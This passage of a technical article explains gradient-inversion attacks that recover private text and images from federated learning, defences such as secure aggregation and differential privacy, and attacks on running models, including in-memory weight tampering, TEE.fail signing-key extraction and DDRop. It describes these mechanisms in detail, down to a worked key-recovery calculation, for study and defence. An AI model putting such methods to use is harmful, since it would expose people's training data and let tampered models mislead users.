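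Other attacks change only the weights. In Fishing, the server makes the model less confident about a chosen class, so that images in that class dominate the averaged gradient. Geiping and colleagues swapped two rows of weights in the last layer of a trained network, which made its predictions disagree with correct labels and its gradients larger and more revealing. Several of these methods required the server to know what kind of data the participants had, but *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes a method that requires only the range of possible values. This method assumes that each participant sends one gradient computed on all its data.

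Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because participants can detect the changes. Participants can detect an unexpected extra layer, but only if their software checks for it. In many systems the server's operator also writes that software, and a phone user is unlikely to inspect the software or the model.

### Sentences from language models

Text at first seemed harder to recover than images, because a small error in an embedding can produce a different word, while a small error in a pixel barely changes the image. On GPT-2, an attack called LAMP recovered 73% of the words in single short sentences but only 9% from batches of eight.

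*DAGER* (2024) turned this difficulty into an advantage, because a language model has a fixed vocabulary and an attacker can test every token in it. As in the single-layer derivation, a layer's gradient is its inputs multiplied by error signals, but here the products are summed over many tokens. Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the batch's token embeddings.

If embeddings had only three numbers, the embeddings in a batch of two tokens would define a plane through the origin, and every column of the gradient would lie in it. An attacker could find the two tokens by testing which embeddings in the vocabulary lie in the plane, because any other token's embedding almost certainly wouldn't. The attacker could then use the next layer's gradient to work out which tokens follow each other. But if the batch had three tokens, their embeddings would span the whole space, and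 every token in the vocabulary would pass the test.

The attack therefore works only while the batch has fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers. GPT-2 has 768 and the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 has 4,096. This is the share of words *DAGER* recovered from film reviews:

| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 98.0% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.8% | 97.9% |
| 128 | 0% | 99.7% |

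A larger model can thus leak more text, whereas deeper image classifiers leaked less. The attack still recovered about 95% of the words after ten local passes over the data. It worked nearly as well when participants trained only LoRA's added matrices.

Research in 2026 extended these attacks to larger batches and other ways of training. *SOMP* (2026) reports its largest gains over earlier methods on long texts and large batches. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on models in which participants train only small added parts, because most earlier work assumed they train every weight. According to *FedSpy-LLM* (2026), most attacks had been limited in practice because they needed small batches and access to all of a model's parameters.

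In November, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed that the attacker doesn't have to run the server. Every participant receives the weights before and after a round and can calculate the average gradient G from the difference. With c participants, the attacker removes their own gradient G_own to get the average of the others:

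R = (cG − G_own) / (c − 1)

The attacker identifies which tokens occur in R, assembles them into likely sentences and calculates each sentence's gradient. If a sentence's gradient is present in R at a consistent strength, the attacker accepts the sentence and subtracts its contribution from R. Each subtraction makes the remaining sentences easier to find, so the attacker repeats the process.

In one test, four other participants contributed 32 short film-review excerpts each. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 excerpts word for word, and seven more passes recovered another 49. The attack worked beyond the limit that stopped *DAGER*, since the batch had up to 2,048 tokens and the model's embeddings had only 768 numbers. The paper's summary reports recovery of up to 80.2% for batches with up to four times as many tokens as an embedding has numbers. In a smaller test, the attack recovered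 all 32 email excerpts, each at most 48 tokens long.

Success fell to a little over 40% with 512 sentences, even though each was only eight tokens long. According to the paper's summary, every accepted sentence was correct, but with texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of those accepted were wrong. The full method works only on one family of language models, in which two parts of each layer run in parallel. A reduced version for other models is less precise.

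### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the participants' gradients without access to any individual gradient. In the usual scheme, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have gradients of 3, 5 and 4. Anna and Ben agree on the random number 10, Anna and Carla on 7, and Ben and Carla on 2. Anna sends 3 + 10 + 7 = 20, Ben sends 5 − 10 + 2 = −3, and Carla sends 4 − 7 − 2 = −5. The total is 12, the same as 3 + 5 + 4, but no single message reveals a gradient. Real systems use much larger random numbers and wrap around at a fixed limit, so every masked value is equally likely. They also need a way to cancel the numbers of participants who drop out. Because the random numbers cancel exactly, masking doesn't reduce accuracy, apart from some rounding.

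Secure aggregation protects individual gradients but not what their sum reveals. Huang and colleagues point out that the server can still attack the sum as if it came from one large batch. Shrikanth and colleagues' method starts from the average, so secure aggregation would not hinder it.

It also offers little protection in a small group. With only two participants, each can subtract its own contribution from the total to get the other's exactly. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct the other's data, and the project was not extended. Nobody reported a reconstruction, and the regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning.

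A dishonest server can create the same situation in a large group by adding fake participants. If it controls everyone except Anna, it knows all the other gradients and can subtract them from the total.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from the result, whatever method they use. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

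P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means the results are almost equally likely with or without that person's data. With ε = 0.1, including the data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, apart from a tiny allowance δ. With ε = 5, it could raise the probability almost 150-fold, so calling a system "differentially private" means little unless ε is given.

The usual method caps the length of each example's gradient and then adds random noise. With a cap of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The cap limits how much one example can affect the sum, and the noise hides what remains. Capping alone isn't enough, because it doesn't change the gradient's direction. Shrikanth and colleagues recovered 100 of 128 sentences from capped gradients, but none at any level of noise they tried.

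A little noise doesn't always protect the data. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) adapted *DAGER*'s test to noisy gradients. It searches for the embeddings closest to the plane, whereas *DAGER* required a token to lie almost exactly in it. On Gemma 3 4B, a language model from Google, *TIGER* recovered more than 70% of the words with noise of up to σ = 0.001, while *DAGER* recovered almost nothing. *Learning to Invert* (2022) had already warned that testing a defence only against existing attacks can create a false sense of security.

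More noise also makes the model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Change to the gradients | Model's accuracy | Stopped their attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 1% or less | Yes |
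| Rounding to 16 bits | 76.1% | No |
| Rounding to 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

The lowest level of noise that stopped the attack reduced accuracy by 31 percentage points. This experiment tested noise against one attack and did not establish a value of ε. Zhu and colleagues preferred to set the smallest numbers in the gradient to zero, which made the recovered images unrecognisable once more than about 20% of the numbers were zeroed. Huang and colleagues caution that such thresholds come from weak early attacks. They also cite research in which training on other data first and using batches of around 4,000 examples reduced the accuracy lost to differential privacy.

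The amount of noise also depends on who adds it. Suppose hiding one participant takes noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 100 participants. A trusted server can add this noise once to the sum. If participants don't trust the server, each has to add the full amount, and the standard deviation of the noise in the sum rises to √100 = 10.

As a compromise, each participant could add noise of only 0.1 and rely on secure aggregation to hide the individual gradients, which would bring the noise in the sum back to 1. But a server with 99 fake participants could leave out their noise and see the remaining person's gradient with only a tenth of the intended noise. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) used fake participants to recover users' data from a system that combined both defences. According to the paper, people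 should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves, but most systems are unlikely to choose the second option because it makes the model so much worse.

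## Protecting a running model: the Eclypsium demonstration and TEE.fail

Participants in federated learning can add noise to their data before sending it, but a company that runs its model on a rented server can't protect its weights that way, because the server needs the real numbers. Encryption keeps a file secret on a disk or while it crosses a network. But according to an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, running a model requires direct access to the weights and inputs, so the server has to decrypt them first. Whoever controls the server may then be able to read or change them.

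### Changing weights after the check

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published an attack on running models. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), Nvidia was its partner in the demonstration.

Before a model starts, the operator can compare its files with the publisher's signed list of hashes. The server then copies the weights into its own memory and the GPU's. A component with enough privileges can change them there while the files on disk still match their hashes. Eclypsium calls this difference between the verified files and the running model an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

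In one example, the researchers remotely altered the weights so that the model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, the altered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking medical help at once. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing.

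Altered weights can change a forecast by shifting the model's logits. Suppose the logits for "yes" and "no" are 1 and 2, which softmax turns into probabilities of 27% and 73%. If the altered weights add 2 to the logit for "yes", the probabilities become 73% and 27%. A chatbot writes its forecast as text, but the same kind of shift can change which number it is most likely to write.

Two examples don't show how reliably an attacker can steer a model. The live Trojan attack of 2020 had already changed weights in memory and measured the result, although on much smaller models. A change that affects few answers would be hard to spot in a model that writes code. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes Eclypsium's warning that an attacker could bias such a model towards "selecting an unsafe dependency", which means building insecure outside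 code into a program.

### The access the attack assumes

Kalaycı (2026) writes in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* that an attacker can get in through the data processing unit (DPU), a network card that has its own processor and can read and change the code and data in the server's memory. Another way in is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard that administrators use to manage the server remotely. Certain protective settings must also be off. The reported minute presumably covers only the change to the model, since taking over a DPU or BMC could take much longer.

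Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. Eclypsium doesn't really contradict this, since it says the protections work only if operators configure and use them properly. They disagree about how often operators do this, and the demonstration provides no evidence either way.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells a platform for checking the hardware and firmware of AI data centres, and it belongs to Nvidia's programme for startups. But two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible, and Nvidia did not dispute that the attack works when the protections are off. Eclypsium briefed two US government agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

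### Firmware and drivers

Besides the DPU and the BMC, Geller lists memory controllers, other firmware and the host computer's software as components that could change a running model, and calls the host the easiest target. The host's graphics driver helps move the weights to the GPU, so a malicious driver could replace some of them on the way.

How hard the attack is to remove depends on the route. Restarting the model loads the original weights, but a malicious driver would alter them again. Reinstalling the operating system removes the driver, but not malicious code in the BMC, which has its own firmware. Eclypsium had earlier described flaws in the BMCs of Nvidia's DGX servers that would let a remote attacker install a lasting backdoor and control all the software on the server, including its language models.

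In September 2026, todb's *Lights Out* disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, a widely used open-source BMC firmware, including some that let an attacker bypass the login. Such flaws make the access in Eclypsium's scenario more plausible, especially where an operator has left the BMC reachable from the internet, but they don't disable the memory protections that Nvidia relies on.

### Isolating the model from the server

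The main proposed defense is a trusted execution environment (TEE), processor hardware that isolates a program from everything else on the computer. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while its TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines (simulated computers that can share one server). The processor encrypts the protected memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. Neither a DPU that reads the memory directly nor an administrator with full control of the operating system can get usable data from it.

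Nvidia brought the idea to GPUs with the H100 in 2023. In its confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from directly accessing protected memory and encrypts the data that crosses the PCIe connection. This encryption would also stop the Hermes Attack, which relied on that data being unencrypted.

Isolation alone doesn't help a remote customer, who can't tell whether it is on. Attestation is meant to solve this by having the chip sign a statement about the software it is running.

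### Checking a GPU before releasing the weights

Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes an exchange that shows how a customer can use such a statement:

1. The customer encrypts the weights, sends them to the cloud provider and leaves the key with a program called a key broker.
2. The protected virtual machine asks the broker for a random number that nobody has used before.
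3. The CPU computes a hash of the software in the virtual machine, called a measurement. It signs a statement that contains the measurement, the random number and a public key belonging to the virtual machine. If the customer requires it, the GPU signs a statement about its own firmware and settings.
4. The broker checks the signatures, and checks that their certificates come from the chip makers and that nobody has revoked them. It also checks the random number and compares the measurement with the values the customer has approved.
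5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the virtual machine's public key. If anything doesn't match, it sends no key.

The random number prevents a dishonest provider from replaying a statement the server signed before someone tampered with it. The public key ensures that only the virtual machine named in the statement can decrypt the model's key, so the provider gains nothing by showing the broker a genuine statement and having the key sent to a different machine. A customer who wants to protect private data instead of weights can make the same checks before sending the data.

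Attestation could also help with the problem Eclypsium raised. The broker can refuse any server whose statement shows that the important protections are turned off, so the customer doesn't have to trust the provider to leave them on.

The statement covers only what the chip measures. It does not reveal a hardware Trojan, because the circuit that computes and signs the measurement may be part of the same altered chip. It also does not reveal a backdoor in the model. If the approved weights already contain PoTrojan's extra neurons, the server will load them and protect them from tampering.

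### TEE.fail

All these checks depend on the chip's signing key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025), an attack that recovers such keys. They placed a device called an interposer between the processor and a DDR5 memory module, the current type in servers, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the team built theirs from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000.

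The attack works without breaking the encryption. SC Media notes that Intel and AMD use a deterministic encryption mode called AES-XTS. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the memory bus both times.

Suppose a program writes four secret binary digits to the same address, one after another, and the interposer records the ciphertexts 9F, 9F, 41 and 9F. The attacker can't decrypt 9F, but knows that the first, second and fourth digits are equal and the third is different. Of the 16 possible sequences, only 0010 and 1101 remain.

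Repetitions like these can expose a signing key. Intel's attestation statements use a signature scheme called ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number k for every signature. The two published parts of the signature, r and s, satisfy

s × k = z + r × d (mod n)

where z is a hash of the signed statement, d is the private key and n is a public constant. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Anyone who learns k from a single signature can work out the private key:

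d = (s × k − z) / r (mod n)

With n = 11, suppose the attacker sees r = 2, s = 8 and z = 5, and learns from the ciphertexts that k = 3. Then s × k − z is 24 − 5 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11. Dividing 8 by r gives a private key of 4. The same calculation works for real keys, which are about 77 digits long.

Chuang and colleagues extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's system rated as trustworthy. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's newest processors, didn't stop the attack. It prevents software on the host from reading encrypted memory, but the interposer reads the ciphertext from the wires.

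The stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, although the researchers did not have to break into the GPU. A customer normally relies on signed statements about both the CPU and the GPU. With a stolen CPU key, an attacker can sign a false statement that a program is running in a protected virtual machine. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can then run AI workloads without any TEE protection. The customer's checks still pass, and the weights or data end up in memory the attacker can read.

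The attacker needs physical access to a machine, but not necessarily the one the customer believes they are using. Someone could buy a genuine server, extract its key at home and use that key to pass off an unprotected computer as a safe one. The fraud would work until the manufacturer found out and revoked the key. A customer could reduce this risk by accepting only chips that a trusted provider has registered in a guarded data centre.

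Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix, according to SC Media. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. This is consistent with AMD's technical documents, but it offers no solution for a customer worried about the provider's own staff.

### From reading memory to changing it

TEE.fail only monitors the memory bus. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that changes what the processor reads. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that its interposer costs under $200. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief physical access to insert the device.

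DDRop exploits the lack of a guarantee called freshness. The processor can decrypt a value from memory but can't check whether it is the latest one written there. Suppose an address holds the encrypted value 7 and the processor tries to replace it with 0. If the interposer blocks the write, the old ciphertext remains and still decrypts to 7. The interposer also blocks the signal that would report the error, so the processor continues with the wrong value.

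On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to keep the trusted firmware from clearing a new page table. Entries they had prepared stayed in the table and let their own virtual machine reach protected memory. They read another virtual machine's private data and switched that machine into debug mode, though they showed both results only in TDX's default mode. They also overwrote the measurement that a virtual machine uses to prove how it started, which gives an attacker a second way to pass a customer's checks, one that doesn't need a stolen key.

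Both attacks would be harder if the processor gave every block of memory a version number and included it in the encryption. The same value would then encrypt differently each time it was written, and an old value would have the wrong number. But an 8-byte number for each 64-byte block would add 12.5% to the memory needed, and the processor would have to spend time reading and updating the numbers and protect them from tampering. Manufacturers left out version numbers so that the encryption could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

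### Which attackers the protection still stops

TEEs remain valuable against remote attackers. An attacker who takes over the host's operating system, BMC or DPU should not be able to change the weights of a properly isolated model, so Eclypsium's attack would normally fail. The exceptions come from flaws in the processors. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection with software alone. In 2024, HyperTheft extracted a model's weights through patterns in ciphertexts. In February 2025, Google reported a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, on AMD chips. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, and customers can then use attestation to reject servers that lack the updates.

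A dishonest cloud operator is harder to stop. An administrator who works only over the network faces the same barriers as a remote attacker. But the company also owns the building and can send a technician to install an interposer, which a customer could not detect from the attestation. Cameras, locks and a rule that nobody enters alone would make this riskier for a single employee, but they offer little protection against a dishonest company, which controls them. The operator can also deny service at any time by switching the server off, which no TEE prevents.

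Current server TEEs can't be relied on against someone with physical access and the right equipment, but they still protect against simpler thefts. A thief who pulls out a memory module or reads it with an ordinary probe gets only ciphertext, and needs TEE.fail's method or a similar one to learn anything from it.

### Checking the weights while the model runs

The operator could narrow the integrity gap by checking the weights again during use. However, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs note in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes. Sending the weights between the CPU and the GPU also gives an attacker a chance to alter them after the check. The researchers therefore propose hashing the weights on the GPU that uses them.

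Their method arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. The GPU hashes each block of weights, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash represents the whole model. With 1,024 blocks, a program can check one block by computing its hash and combining it with ten others, one at each level of the tree. After a small update to the model, the GPU only has to recompute the branches that changed.

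Spoczynski and Melara write that this reduces signing from minutes to seconds and adds less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The second figure looks optimistic, because they give GPU memory speeds as 1 terabyte a second or more, and at 1 terabyte a second, reading a gigabyte alone takes a millisecond.

Even if checks are frequent, an attacker who restores the original weights before the next one would escape detection. Checking random blocks at unpredictable times would make the attack riskier. If the change affects one block in 1,000 and the operator checks ten random blocks every second, the operator has about a 45% chance of catching it within a minute.

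As with the checksums against Rowhammer, the result is useful only if the attacker can't falsify it. Spoczynski and Melara's framework does not yet have hardware attestation or tamper-proof verification. Both depend on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a virtual machine's protection to a GPU.

A model's answers also depend on adapters (small sets of added weights, such as LoRA's), system prompts and other data in memory, which Eclypsium's report lists as possible targets. An attacker could probably produce the bad advice about chest pain by adding a sentence to the system prompt, without changing the hash of the weights. An operator can hash the system prompt and adapters too, but the intermediate results of a conversation change with every token, so the operator has no fixed hash to compare them with and has to protect them by isolation.

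### Binding weights to approved hardware

The exchange with the key broker comes from the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026. It is for developers who deliver a model to a customer's own servers, for example because a government wants the model to stay in the country. The weights remain encrypted until the servers prove that they meet the developer's conditions. The developer can withdraw access later if those conditions change, so the standard provides an openly declared kill switch for the model.

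OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public version is much less convincing as a test of security. Pogorelec found that the public demonstration runs the broker and the protected workload in one ordinary program, with artificial evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests cover the logic of the exchange but skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A developer would have to test the actual servers separately.

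The standard also has a harder problem to solve than ordinary cloud computing. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the standard is meant to protect the model from the customer, but the customer owns the servers and can open them without anyone's permission. TEE.fail and DDRop need this kind of access. OPAQUE acknowledges physical attacks. A signature can be valid even if someone has already stolen the key that made it. The standard would stop a customer from copying the files to an unapproved computer, but a government or company willing to use an interposer could probably still get the weights.
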